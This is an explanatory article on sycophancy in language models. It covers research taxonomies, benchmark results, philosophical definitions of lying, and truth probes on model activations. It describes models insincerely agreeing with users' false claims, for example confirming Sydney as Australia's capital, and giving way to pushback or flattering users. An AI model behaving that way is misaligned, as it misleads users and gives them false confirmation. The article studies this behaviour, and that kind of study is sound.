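# When agreeing with the user counts as lying and when it does not

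## Sycophancy and three ways of agreeing

In artificial intelligence research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the merits warrant. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to the text it receives, such as the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have applied the word broadly, to behaviours that have little in common except that the user gets the answer they were hoping for. Three short exchanges illustrate the range.

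A user insists to a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model replies, "You're right, it's Sydney," although it answers "Canberra" when other people ask without giving an opinion.

Another user asks what year a provincial museum opened. The model names a year to which it assigns a probability of only 70%. The user says this is wrong and names a different year. The model replies, "You're right," and changes its answer.

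The last user is choosing between two company names, already likes one, and wants the reasons as blunt bullet points without pleasantries. The model follows that format and goes along with the user's preference, writing, "You're right, go with that one."

### What "you're right" can mean

A model's neutral answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains no opinion from the user. In the Sydney exchange, the neutral answer is correct, and the user has added only insistence. If the model's internal representations still mark "Sydney is the capital" as false while it writes that Sydney is the capital, its agreement is insincere and looks much like a lie. Whether it is a lie depends on what lying requires (on some definitions, an intention to deceive) and on whether a program can meet that requirement. Behaviour alone can't show that the agreement is insincere, because the model would also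 answer "Canberra" to one person and "Sydney" to another if the user's insistence had changed its own estimate of the facts.

The museum case is different. A well-calibrated model is wrong about three times in ten when it gives its answer a probability of 70%, and a user who objects may have the museum's brochure. Deference means moving towards the user's view because the user's word counts as evidence. It can be warranted or excessive, depending on the strength of the evidence, but even a model that defers too easily is reporting a real change in its estimate.

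When the model agrees with the user about the company name, there is hardly a fact to misstate. The model is fitting its format, tone and choice to what the user wants, which is preference adaptation, and "you're right" is a courtesy. If the user had asked whether a competitor already owned the name, agreeing would no longer be just a courtesy, because that question has a factual answer.

All these users read the same two words, "you're right." The one who asked about Australia leaves with a false belief and the impression that a second source has confirmed it. The museum visitor needs to know how much doubt remains about either year, which the flat agreement hides. The founder has lost nothing. None of them can tell from the words alone which kind of agreement they have received.

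The three exchanges also differ in what training needs to fix. In the Sydney exchange, the model already gives the right answer and needs to keep to it. In the museum exchange, it needs to weigh the objection properly and say how sure it is. Nothing needs fixing in the bullet-point exchange.

### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document and has learned many facts, such as the capital of Australia, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

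OpenAI outlined the later stages of training in May 2025, shortly after it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o. The company first applies supervised fine-tuning to the base model, which learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the answers receive scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from several sources. When they are based on people's judgments of which answer is better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both are forms of preference training, and both could teach the model to agree with users if the people judging the answers like to be agreed with.

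When a model processes a sentence, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then recalculates those numbers in layer after layer before it produces any output. These intermediate numbers are its activations. Users never see them, but researchers with access to the model can record them and train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a property such as whether a statement is true. When the model's sincerity is in question, researchers can therefore use its activations, as well as its output, to test the claim that it "knows" better than what it says.

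### One word for all of it

The word "sycophant" has changed meaning before. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Greek *sykophantēs*, "one who shows the fig", which meant a false accuser in classical Athens. The sense of a servile flatterer came much later, and the reason for the reference to figs is uncertain. Modern dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of the powerful to gain some advantage. By that definition, only the Sydney exchange of the three cases could count as sycophancy, because the other two involve no insincerity.

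Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that research on language models has mostly dropped motive from the definition of sycophancy. Researchers can seldom observe an intention by looking at outputs, so most define sycophancy as a pattern in which the output leans towards the user. All three exchanges show this pattern.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the output concerns the user's position (a claim or opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). The second is whether it favours the user explicitly, through open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, tone or omission. The table gives the number of papers for each combination, and a paper can count in more than one.

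| What the output leans towards | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position: facts and logic | 44 | 11 |
| Position: opinions, tastes, values | 30 | 16 |
| Person: ability and character | 12 | 1 |
| Person: emotions | 11 | 5 |

The Sydney exchange belongs in the cell with the most papers, which covers outputs that contradict a correct answer in the direction of the user's error. The company name goes one row down, with opinions and tastes. The blunt style belongs, if anywhere, with implicit leaning towards the person, a cell with only one paper. The museum date exchange belongs in the same cell as Sydney if the model's first answer was right, but doesn't fit that cell's definition if it was wrong. The model's confidence doesn't affect the placement, because the taxonomy sorts outputs by content and form. The taxonomy describes well what researchers have studied, but it was not meant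 to determine which agreements are insincere.

The same team then asked 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% attributed it primarily to preference training. However, any two of them are likely to disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. The average rating over all 106 experts was very stable (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18.

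Some of the items are close to the three exchanges. Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back got the highest rating, 2.13. Changing from an incorrect to a correct one was rated within 0.15 of neutral, though experts disagreed widely. Mirroring the user's communication style was rated slightly non-sycophantic, at −0.27. On average, then, experts distinguish cases like the Sydney one from cases like the other two. They did so based on outcomes, though, and no item covered what the model internally represented as true or how confident it was before the user spoke.

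When the leaning was toward users' positions, it made almost no difference whether it was open or subtle (averages of 1.13 and 1.20). The difference was large when the leaning was toward users as people. Open praise and validation averaged 1.15, while the same deference conveyed through tone or softened criticism averaged only 0.14. The sample was mostly academic and two thirds American, so companies that write the rules for their own models were poorly represented.

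### Gemini at both ends of the ranking

Loose use of the word "sycophancy" has produced at least one contradiction, which Ye and colleagues use as an example. One benchmark, or standard test, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, and another ranks it as the least.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) report the unfavourable result in *SycEval*. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers with rebuttals ranging from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. They counted any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy. By that count, Gemini had the highest rate, at 62.47%.

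Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, studied social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", which is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's desired self-image. They gave 11 models requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts, and measured, among other things, how often a reply validated the user's feelings or accepted the user's framing of events. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, GPT-4o validated the writer 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did. Compared with the same commenters, Gemini validated the writer about as often and accepted the writer's framing 21 points less often. Cheng and colleagues call Gemini consistently the least sycophantic model, which slightly overstates its results, since Alibaba's Qwen validated users less on general advice.

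Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference in subject. One test covers agreement about facts and the other covers social behaviour, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. That is fair, but the tests also used different models, Gemini 1.5 Pro in one and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in the other. In addition, the SycEval total combines changes that leave the user better informed with changes that leave the user worse informed. Only 9.25 of Gemini's 62.47 points were changes from right to wrong, against 14.40 for ChatGPT and 18.31 for Claude. By this measure Gemini had the best record of the three in SycEval as well, which removes much of the contradiction.

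Gemini may still be sycophantic despite this. A model that gives in to everyone will also give in to users who are right, so we cannot tell from the number of changed answers, even if many are improvements, whether Gemini used sound judgment or simply gave in.

Pulipaka and colleagues checked both benchmarks for this kind of mixing. They repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. With a capable model as the grader, the procedure marked 40 replies to the strongest rebuttal as sycophantic. Nine of the 40 were valid corrections of a wrong answer. In another 11, the model had kept its correct answer, and the grader had misread a change in wording.

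One test of ELEPHANT used 50 specially written pairs of replies. The replies in each pair opened with the same warm sentence but reached opposite conclusions, one supported by the facts of the case and the other siding with the user. The benchmark's validation measure flagged all 50 of the well-founded replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its framing measure did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the well-founded replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but in a further test it also flagged most of the correct replies. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that whether validation is appropriate depends heavily on context, but a developer who reads only the score won't see that context.

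### What a single remedy does

Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user hold ten-turn conversations with eight models released in 2026. They scored each conversation twice, once for whether the model gave way on the substance and once for whether it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared about themselves. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave way on the substance in 26% to 64% of the scenarios written to test it. The second failure was rare, except in xAI's Grok 4.6.

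An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate of failures on substance in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its rate of cold or dismissive replies from 5.5% to 41.8%. Coldness increased in all eight models, and the increase was statistically significant in five. A more careful prompt, which asked for firmness on the facts and proportionate warmth, cut Gemini's failures on substance to 24.9% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows that the trade-off can be softened but gives little evidence of how well the same wording would work elsewhere.

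Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to write replies that would score well on ELEPHANT, with no sympathy and no hedging. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged 2.5% of the 200 replies, but the researchers' own test failed 56.5% of them for coldness. Training might have a different effect from instructions given at the time of use, but a trainer who relied on ELEPHANT's validation measure could make a model cold without noticing.

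In this study, the downside was less courtesy. The researchers also included scenarios in which the user brings good new evidence, as the museum visitor might, and their automated judge recorded no refusals to update in 16 runs. This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence that the models defer when they should, because in a separate check with GPT-5.6-Luna the model's first answer was often already correct, which left it little to revise.

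## What makes a statement a lie

Suppose a human adviser had taken part in the Sydney exchange. She knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user insists it is Sydney, and she says, "You're right, it's Sydney." Most people would call that a lie, but philosophers have argued over what makes something a lie at least since Augustine wrote *De mendacio* around 395. In this debate, philosophers assume a human speaker with beliefs and intentions. Whether a language model has these is a separate question.

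### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is telling someone else something you believe to be false with the intention that they believe it. This definition has four conditions (a statement, the speaker's belief that it is false, an addressee and an intention to deceive), and philosophers have disputed each of them.

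A statement needs conventional signs. People can lie by nodding or in Morse code, but not by wearing a wig or faking a limp, even if they fool someone. Silence counts as a statement only where it has an agreed meaning. Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California, committed perjury by saying nothing and keeping his hand down, because the court took this as a negative answer.

Some psychologists use "lying" for any deliberate deception, whether or not it involves a statement. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, objects that this goes against ordinary usage, since dyeing one's hair can deceive people but isn't lying. Pictures are a harder case. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, imagines a woman who doctors a photograph so that two people appear to be kissing, then sends it to a friend without comment. In a survey he ran with Alex Wiegmann, participants rated such pictures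 as lies about as readily as they did false sentences, so "statement" may have to cover more than words.

On the traditional definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner still lied on this definition, because he believed his comrade was somewhere else.

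The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks that a lie must also be false. In his example, a man and his friend are fishing when their lines cross without either noticing. The man believes he caught the small fish, tells his father he caught a very large one, and happens to be right. Carson calls this an attempted lie. Most survey evidence goes against him. In 1981 Coleman and Kay found that a large majority of participants called a true but disbelieved statement a lie, and in 2015 more than 80% did so when Turri and Turri simply asked whether the speaker had lied. Carson's view did better in a second survey, in which Turri and Turri asked participants to choose whether the speaker "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied", and 90% chose the latter. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that people chose this answer to indicate that the statement was true. When they added to both options that the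 statement had turned out to be true, a clear majority answered that the speaker had lied. As Viebahn concludes, ordinary usage seems to allow for true lies. An adviser who agrees with a user against her own belief can therefore be lying even if the user turns out to be right.

Under the addressee condition, a speaker can't lie to people who overhear him. If two criminals know that the FBI is tapping their telephone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up, he deceives the agents without lying to them, because he isn't speaking to them. Critics answer that he does lie to them, since he says it for them to hear. The dispute hardly matters for agreement, because there one person answers another directly.

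Requiring an intention to deceive is meant to keep jokes, irony and fiction from counting as lies. But the traditional definition requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the statement itself, and this seems too narrow. In Mahon's counterexample, a crime boss tells a henchman, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss can't hope to convince the henchman, because he suspects him of being an informant, but he wants the henchman to think that his boss believes it. Don Fallis (2010) likewise argues in *Lying and Deception* that the standard definition fails even for lies meant to deceive. One repair is to accept either of two intentions: that the hearer believe the statement, or that the hearer believe the speaker believes it.

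This repair matters more for agreement than for most speech. The user in the Sydney exchange already believed that Sydney was the capital before the adviser spoke, so she can't give him that belief, and she may not care whether he keeps it. She wants him to believe that she agrees. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article Mahon discusses in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, noticed that a speaker can assert something to a listener she knows already believes it. On the traditional wording, a yes-man lies only if he intends the other person's error to continue, whereas on the repaired wording he lies whenever he pretends to share it.

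### Lies that fool nobody

A more radical objection is that liars need not intend to deceive anyone about anything. Carson describes a dean who has conclusive evidence that a student cheated but, fearing lawsuits, punishes only students who confess. The student knows all this and says, "I did not cheat." He thinks it is impossible to deceive the dean, so he can't rationally intend to do so. Still, it seems natural to say he is lying. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie, meaning one that both speaker and hearer know is a lie.

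If the student is lying, something other than deceptive intent must separate lies from jokes. The usual candidate is assertion, which means putting a statement forward as true in such a way that others can hold the speaker responsible for it. Roy Sorensen's version is the shortest: "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe." Others have tried to say what asserting adds to merely saying:

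- For Carson, the speaker warrants the statement, which is to promise or guarantee that it is true. Jennifer Saul requires the speaker to believe that the context is one in which people give such a guarantee.
- Fallis looks to the rules of conversation. A liar intends to break the norm against communicating something false. Mark Antony, who calls Brutus "an honorable man" so that the crowd will think the opposite, does not.
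- Andreas Stokke holds that the speaker proposes to add the statement to the common ground, the stock of things that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes.
- Viebahn and Marsili both speak of commitment. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she communicates.

Mahon's best reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that these accounts may not cover the cases that inspired them. Carson says that two cynical negotiators, each of whom expects the other to misstate his limits, aren't warranting anything and so aren't lying. But the dean also expects a false denial, and the student knows it. If mutual knowledge cancels the negotiators' guarantee, it should cancel the student's too. Stokke's account faces a similar difficulty, because a proposal to add something to the common ground may be too weak to count as an assertion. Two party guests can agree to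 talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass holds something else. They accept a falsehood for the conversation, yet neither seems to be asserting that the drink is a martini.

Ishani Maitra goes further and argues that the student only acts as if he were asserting something. Viebahn answers that the dean could sensibly ask the student, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", but nobody could sensibly ask that of an actor in the middle of a scene. This reply seems right about the student but is less persuasive where everyone speaks under orders. Saul discusses an extreme case of agreement, in which citizens of a totalitarian state must repeat praise of the regime that neither they nor their listeners believe. She finds it unclear whether the citizens are guaranteeing the truth of anything.

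Jennifer Lackey defends a looser link between lying and deception. On her view, a liar must intend to be deceptive, but concealing information counts as being deceptive. The student meets this condition because he conceals his confession, which the dean needs in order to punish him.

*Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (Krstić, 2021) describes a case in which someone appears to lie without intending to deceive the people he is speaking to. A murderer named Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house and can hear him talking to the police. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he is about to lie, but Tony doesn't. Pinocchio says, "Tony definitely isn't in my house," so that his nose will grow and give Tony away. Krstić argues that Pinocchio conceals nothing from the police, because he means the statement and his nose together to reveal the whole truth. Most participants in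 a survey agreed that Pinocchio was lying and that he did not intend to deceive the police.

However, the case is this clear only because it includes a magic nose. In earlier surveys with realistic bald-faced lies, participants called the speakers liars but also thought the speakers intended to deceive. People seem to accept that someone can lie without intending to deceive, but they find few such lies in real life. Marsili reports growing agreement among specialists that the intention isn't necessary. That conclusion looks reasonable, though the evidence from ordinary usage is weaker than the philosophers' confidence suggests. In any case, most insincere agreement differs from the student's denial, because a user who hears "you're right" seldom knows that the adviser disagrees.

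### Misleading without lying

A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was fine, and knows that he has since died in an accident. If the doctor says "He's fine", she lies. If she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most philosophers and ordinary speakers would say that she misleads the woman without lying. Her sentence is true, and the woman draws the false conclusion herself.

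Viebahn distinguishes the two by whether the speaker can consistently deny having made the false claim. The doctor who said "He's fine" cannot, but the doctor who gave the second answer can say she claimed only that the son had been fine when she saw him.

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can lie through what she implies. Saul and Stokke hold content-based views, on which a lie must be in what the words literally say, or very close to it. On commitment-based views, a speaker can also lie through what she implies, provided she takes responsibility for it. The two kinds of view differ over figures of speech. For example, a gardener with a miserable crop who says "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" is responsible for the claim that she has plenty of tomatoes, so commitment-based views can count her statement as a lie even though her words don't literally say that.

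Survey evidence partly supports both sides, because people distinguish lying from misleading but don't draw the line strictly at literal meaning. Weissman and Terkourafi presented participants with 15 stories in which a speaker implied something false, and participants considered the speaker a liar in only two. Wiegmann later repeated the study but stated explicitly that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the false implication, and participants then considered the speaker a liar in nine of the 15. Ratings for implied falsehoods still tend to be well below those for plain lies.

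If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and an adviser replies "You're right," she can't later deny having endorsed that claim, because it is what she was agreeing with, even though her words don't mention Sydney. If she had replied that Sydney is the first city most people think of, she would have misled the user without lying. She might also answer a request for a tour of "the capital, Sydney" with "The capital's best-known beach is Bondi," which takes the error for granted without stating it. Marsili notes that several philosophers think a speaker can lie through such a presupposition. If they are correct, accepting a user's false framing can be a lie even when the reply contains no explicit agreement.

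### When the speaker isn't sure

People sometimes assert things they only partly believe. Philosophers describe these cases using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.5 means the speaker thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false.

Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* considers a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he is plainly lying. If he only thinks that it probably has none, the traditional definition doesn't count his statement as a lie, because he doesn't outright believe it to be false. This seems wrong, and Carson has proposed two corrections to the definition. The stricter one requires the speaker to believe that the statement is at least probably false, while the looser one requires only that he doesn't believe it to be true.

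Marsili finds the strict version of the disbelief condition too narrow and the loose version too broad. If "probably" means a probability of 0.75, the strict version excludes a speaker who thinks his statement has a 60% chance of being false, and there is no good reason to exclude him. The loose version includes people who have no idea whether what they are saying is true. Marsili proposes that a speaker is insincere when he is more confident that his statement is false than that it is true. The table shows which unhedged assertions satisfy each version of the condition.

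| Version of the condition | Credence 0 | Credence 0.25 | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it false (traditional) | yes | no | no | no |
| Believes it at least probably false (Carson, strict) | yes | yes | no | no |
| More confident that it is false than true (Marsili) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does not believe it true (Carson, loose) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A speaker who flatly asserts something at a credence of 0.5 is therefore lying only on the loosest version. Seana Shiffrin accepts that result, holding that people who are agnostic about a claim lie when they assert it without qualification. Marsili's main argument against the loose version concerns speakers who have never considered whether their words are true. It doesn't settle the case of someone who has weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced, because she knows she is claiming more than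 she believes. The examples don't produce firm intuitions about her case either. But even if she isn't lying, her listener will take her to be more confident than she is.

Another approach is to give up the search for a threshold. Krauss, in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that philosophers have neglected the possibility that lying depends on the speaker's degree of belief rather than on belief as such. *Gradual Lies* (2026), a conference paper, defines the degree of lying as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. Phrases such as "I think" weaken an assertion, and "definitely" strengthens it. By this measure, an adviser with a credence of 0.5 who says "you're definitely right" tells a bigger lie than one who says "you're right", and "you may be right" is hardly a lie. The measure accounts for hedging in a way that a yes-or-no definition does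 not. But if a flat statement expresses complete confidence, anyone who flatly states something she is 90% sure of is lying a little, and few people would say that she is.

Whether a speaker overstates or understates his confidence also seems to matter. If George's credence that Iraq has the weapons is 0.75, he misrepresents it by the same amount whether he says that Iraq "certainly" has them (1) or that "perhaps" it does (0.5). But Marsili observes that "certainly" sounds more insincere, because "perhaps" comes across as prudence.

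### Flattery and indifference to the truth

All these conditions compare what a speaker says with what she believes. A flatterer may not have bothered to form a belief.

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, called this attitude "bullshit". A liar has to think he knows the truth, since he is trying to lead someone away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it suits his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot, and isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs about American history. He hides the fact that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him.

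A review in The New Republic, also titled *On Bullshit*, concludes that the bullshitter is a liar after all, "at the meta-level", because he hides his indifference. Under most of the definitions above, hiding it is not lying, because the orator makes no statement about how much he cares about accuracy. He only gives the impression that he cares, and giving a false impression without stating or clearly committing oneself to anything false is misleading rather than lying.

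Frankfurt at first wrote as if lying and bullshitting excluded each other, but he later conceded that advertisers who don't care about the truth may also know that their claims are false, in which case they are doing both. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, try to say when the two overlap. On their test, the truth isn't guiding a speaker if she would have said the same thing for the same reasons had she believed the opposite about its truth.

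Stokke and Fallis apply this idea to two liars. Louise tells a man travelling to Chicago that it always rains there, because she wants to sell him an umbrella. Jerry gets out of a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. Louise would have made the same sales pitch, for the same reason, if she had believed it. If Jerry really had been eating with his mother, he would have mentioned it because it was true. So Louise is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis present this idea as one option among several, and the contrast is delicate, because someone could insist that if Louise had believed it, she too would have mentioned the rain because it was true.

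Flattery fits the test better than umbrella sales do. According to *Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008), flattery is to compliments as lying is to assertions. A flatterer compliments someone to win their favour, and he may know that the compliment is true. It is still worthless as a compliment, because he would just as readily have given a false one if that had been more useful. In Stokke and Fallis's terms, he would say the same thing for the same reason whatever he believed.

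A flatterer therefore isn't necessarily a liar. He lies when he believes his praise is false, but otherwise his praise may happen to be true. Similarly, an adviser who gives way to every objection, sound or unsound, lies only when she says something she disbelieves, though her other answers are also flawed. Frankfurt considers this indifference to the truth a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because people who indulge in it may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. He offers no evidence for this conjecture about character beyond its plausibility.

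### Kind lies, courtesies and performances

Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He thinks it is ugly and too tight, but he says yes. Linguists presented this example to people in Ecuador, and Mahon discusses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as a standard white lie. Jacobo says something he believes is false and wants Teresa to believe it, so his answer meets every condition of the traditional definition of lying, despite his good intentions.

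The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that some kind falsehoods aren't lies. In his view a lie, strictly speaking, violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and people can give up that right. He therefore held that someone who comforts a sick friend by making him believe something false isn't lying, because the friend would presumably consent and so isn't wronged.

Critics have found this definition both too narrow and too lenient. It implies that nobody can lie to a would-be murderer, because he has forfeited his right to the truth, but most people would say that lying to him is possible and perhaps justified. It also lets a speaker escape blame by redescribing what he did. In the case of the sick friend, whether the speaker lied depends on consent that nobody has asked for, and the speaker, who finds the truth awkward, is the one presuming it. Most philosophers therefore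 leave moral conditions out of the definition. On their approach a white lie is a lie, and its kindness affects how wrong it is, if it is wrong at all.

A polite formula is not a lie when both people understand its conventional meaning. If a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she isn't receiving anyone, the servant has conveyed something true. If the visitor instead takes the words literally, he acquires a false belief, and the servant lied if he expected this. Eylon and Heyd similarly distinguish politeness, which people don't expect to be true, from flattery, which works only if the other person takes it as sincere.

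Whether a false statement in a performance is a lie also depends on what both sides understand. Chisholm and Feehan, as Mahon recounts in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, held that people who tell jokes, speak on stage, write novels or test microphones make statements without asserting them, because they don't believe that their listeners have grounds to take them at their word. Frankfurt describes a more casual case, the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion or politics and nobody assumes that they mean what they say. The same understanding exists when a person asks a friend to play a stubborn opponent or to argue for a view that neither of them holds, so the friend's false statements in that role are not lies.

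A shared understanding that someone is performing covers only what they say as part of the performance. Fallis imagines an actor who delivers a line about his short life to make the audience believe that he himself is dying. This is a lie on the traditional definition, but on definitions that require an assertion, it is deception without lying. If an audience member later asks whether he is ill and he says yes, he can no longer defend his answer as part of the play.

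### The three exchanges under each definition

In the Sydney exchange, the adviser plainly states something she believes is false to someone who has every reason to trust her. If she wants him to go on believing it, she is lying under every main definition, except that Grotius's would not count it as a lie if there were some reason to think the user had consented. The definitions differ if she only wants to please him and doesn't care what he believes about Australia. Under the strict traditional wording, she lacks the intention required for a lie. She is still lying under the repaired wording, because she wants him to think she agrees, and under the assertion-based views, because she has vouched for something she disbelieves. If his insistence had changed her mind, she would not be lying under any of the definitions.

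Whether the museum adviser lies when she says "you're right" depends on her credence in the year the user proposed. Her credence in the year she first named was 0.7, so she already overstated her confidence a little if she gave it without a hedge. Her credence in the user's year was therefore at most 0.3. If she agrees without having changed that estimate, she is insincere on Marsili's condition and on Carson's looser one, but not on the traditional wording. It is unclear whether she is insincere on Carson's stricter condition, because a 70% chance of being false may or may not count as "probably" false. If the user's objection raises her credence in the user's year to 0.5, she is a liar only on the loosest condition. At 0.8 she is sincere, and her remaining fault is that she sounds surer than she is.

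Giving the founder the blunt bullet points they asked for can't be a lie, because a format isn't a statement. Replying "You're right, go with that one" can be. The adviser isn't lying if she likes the name, or if she has no preference and the founder understands that she is only being supportive. If she thinks the other name is better, and the founder takes her reply as her honest opinion, she is in Jacobo's position. Because choosing a name is a matter of taste, there is little room to be wrong about it, but people can still lie about what they think of it.

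## Whether a language model can believe, assert and intend

To lie, a speaker must believe something and say otherwise, and most definitions also require an intention or a commitment. The human adviser in the Sydney exchange meets all these conditions. Whether a language model meets any of them is disputed, so it is also disputed whether its false "you're right" can be a lie.

### Prediction and belief

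In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by statistical pattern without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. He allowed that it contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks Wikipedia literally knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

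Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) answer in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this argument confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system earns the reward. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the case with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, yet people keep track of the truth, at least in some areas. Likewise, a system may predict text about Australia better if it keeps track of which city is the capital. The reply doesn't show that any model has beliefs, but it makes the question empirical.

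Asking a model what it believes is a poor way to find out whether it has beliefs, because it may give a reasonable answer without drawing on any internal record. Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the money it wins. However, researchers can record a model's activations, alter them and rerun the model from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

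### Why early truth probes failed

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements covering six subjects, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained each probe on some subjects and tested it on another to see whether it had learned to detect truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 69% and 97%.

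Probes that had scored 81% to 83% on scientific statements scored 37% to 41% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than random guessing. Adding the affirmative versions and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun rejects the statement that it doesn't, so these probes had not found beliefs.

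Another method, developed by Collin Burns and colleagues, does without labels. It presents a probe with pairs of sentences, x⁺ ("The earth is flat") and x⁻ ("The earth is not flat"). If p is the probability the probe assigns to a sentence, training minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalises hedging. Neither term measures truth, so a probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one has an almost perfect loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes had learned roughly this rule in two of the three layers they examined. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible for this kind of probe. The penalty on hedging also pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so the method couldn't recover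 a credence of 0.7 in a museum's opening date even if the model had one.

Better training data has largely fixed the trouble with negation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a classifier, designed with this failure in mind, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual objection, which high accuracy doesn't answer. Researchers can label only uncontroversial statements, and the true ones among these are also commonly believed, found in textbooks and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well. Checking for consistency doesn't help much, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. So when a probe marks "Sydney is the capital" as false, it may have detected only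 that most people would reject the sentence.

A probe can also extract accurate information that plays no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but these forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't use them when he invests.

### What a belief would have to do

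Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that a sentence marked as true is still marked as true when reworded, and is marked as false when negated. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. And the model has to use it to produce its answers.

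The uncle's nephew overlooked the criterion of use, which researchers can test by intervention. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. Researchers have done experiments of this sort with simple true-or-false questions, but not across the whole range of things a model does. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation. This gap is awkward for the study of agreement, because explaining the Sydney exchange means explaining what happened inside the model after the user insisted.

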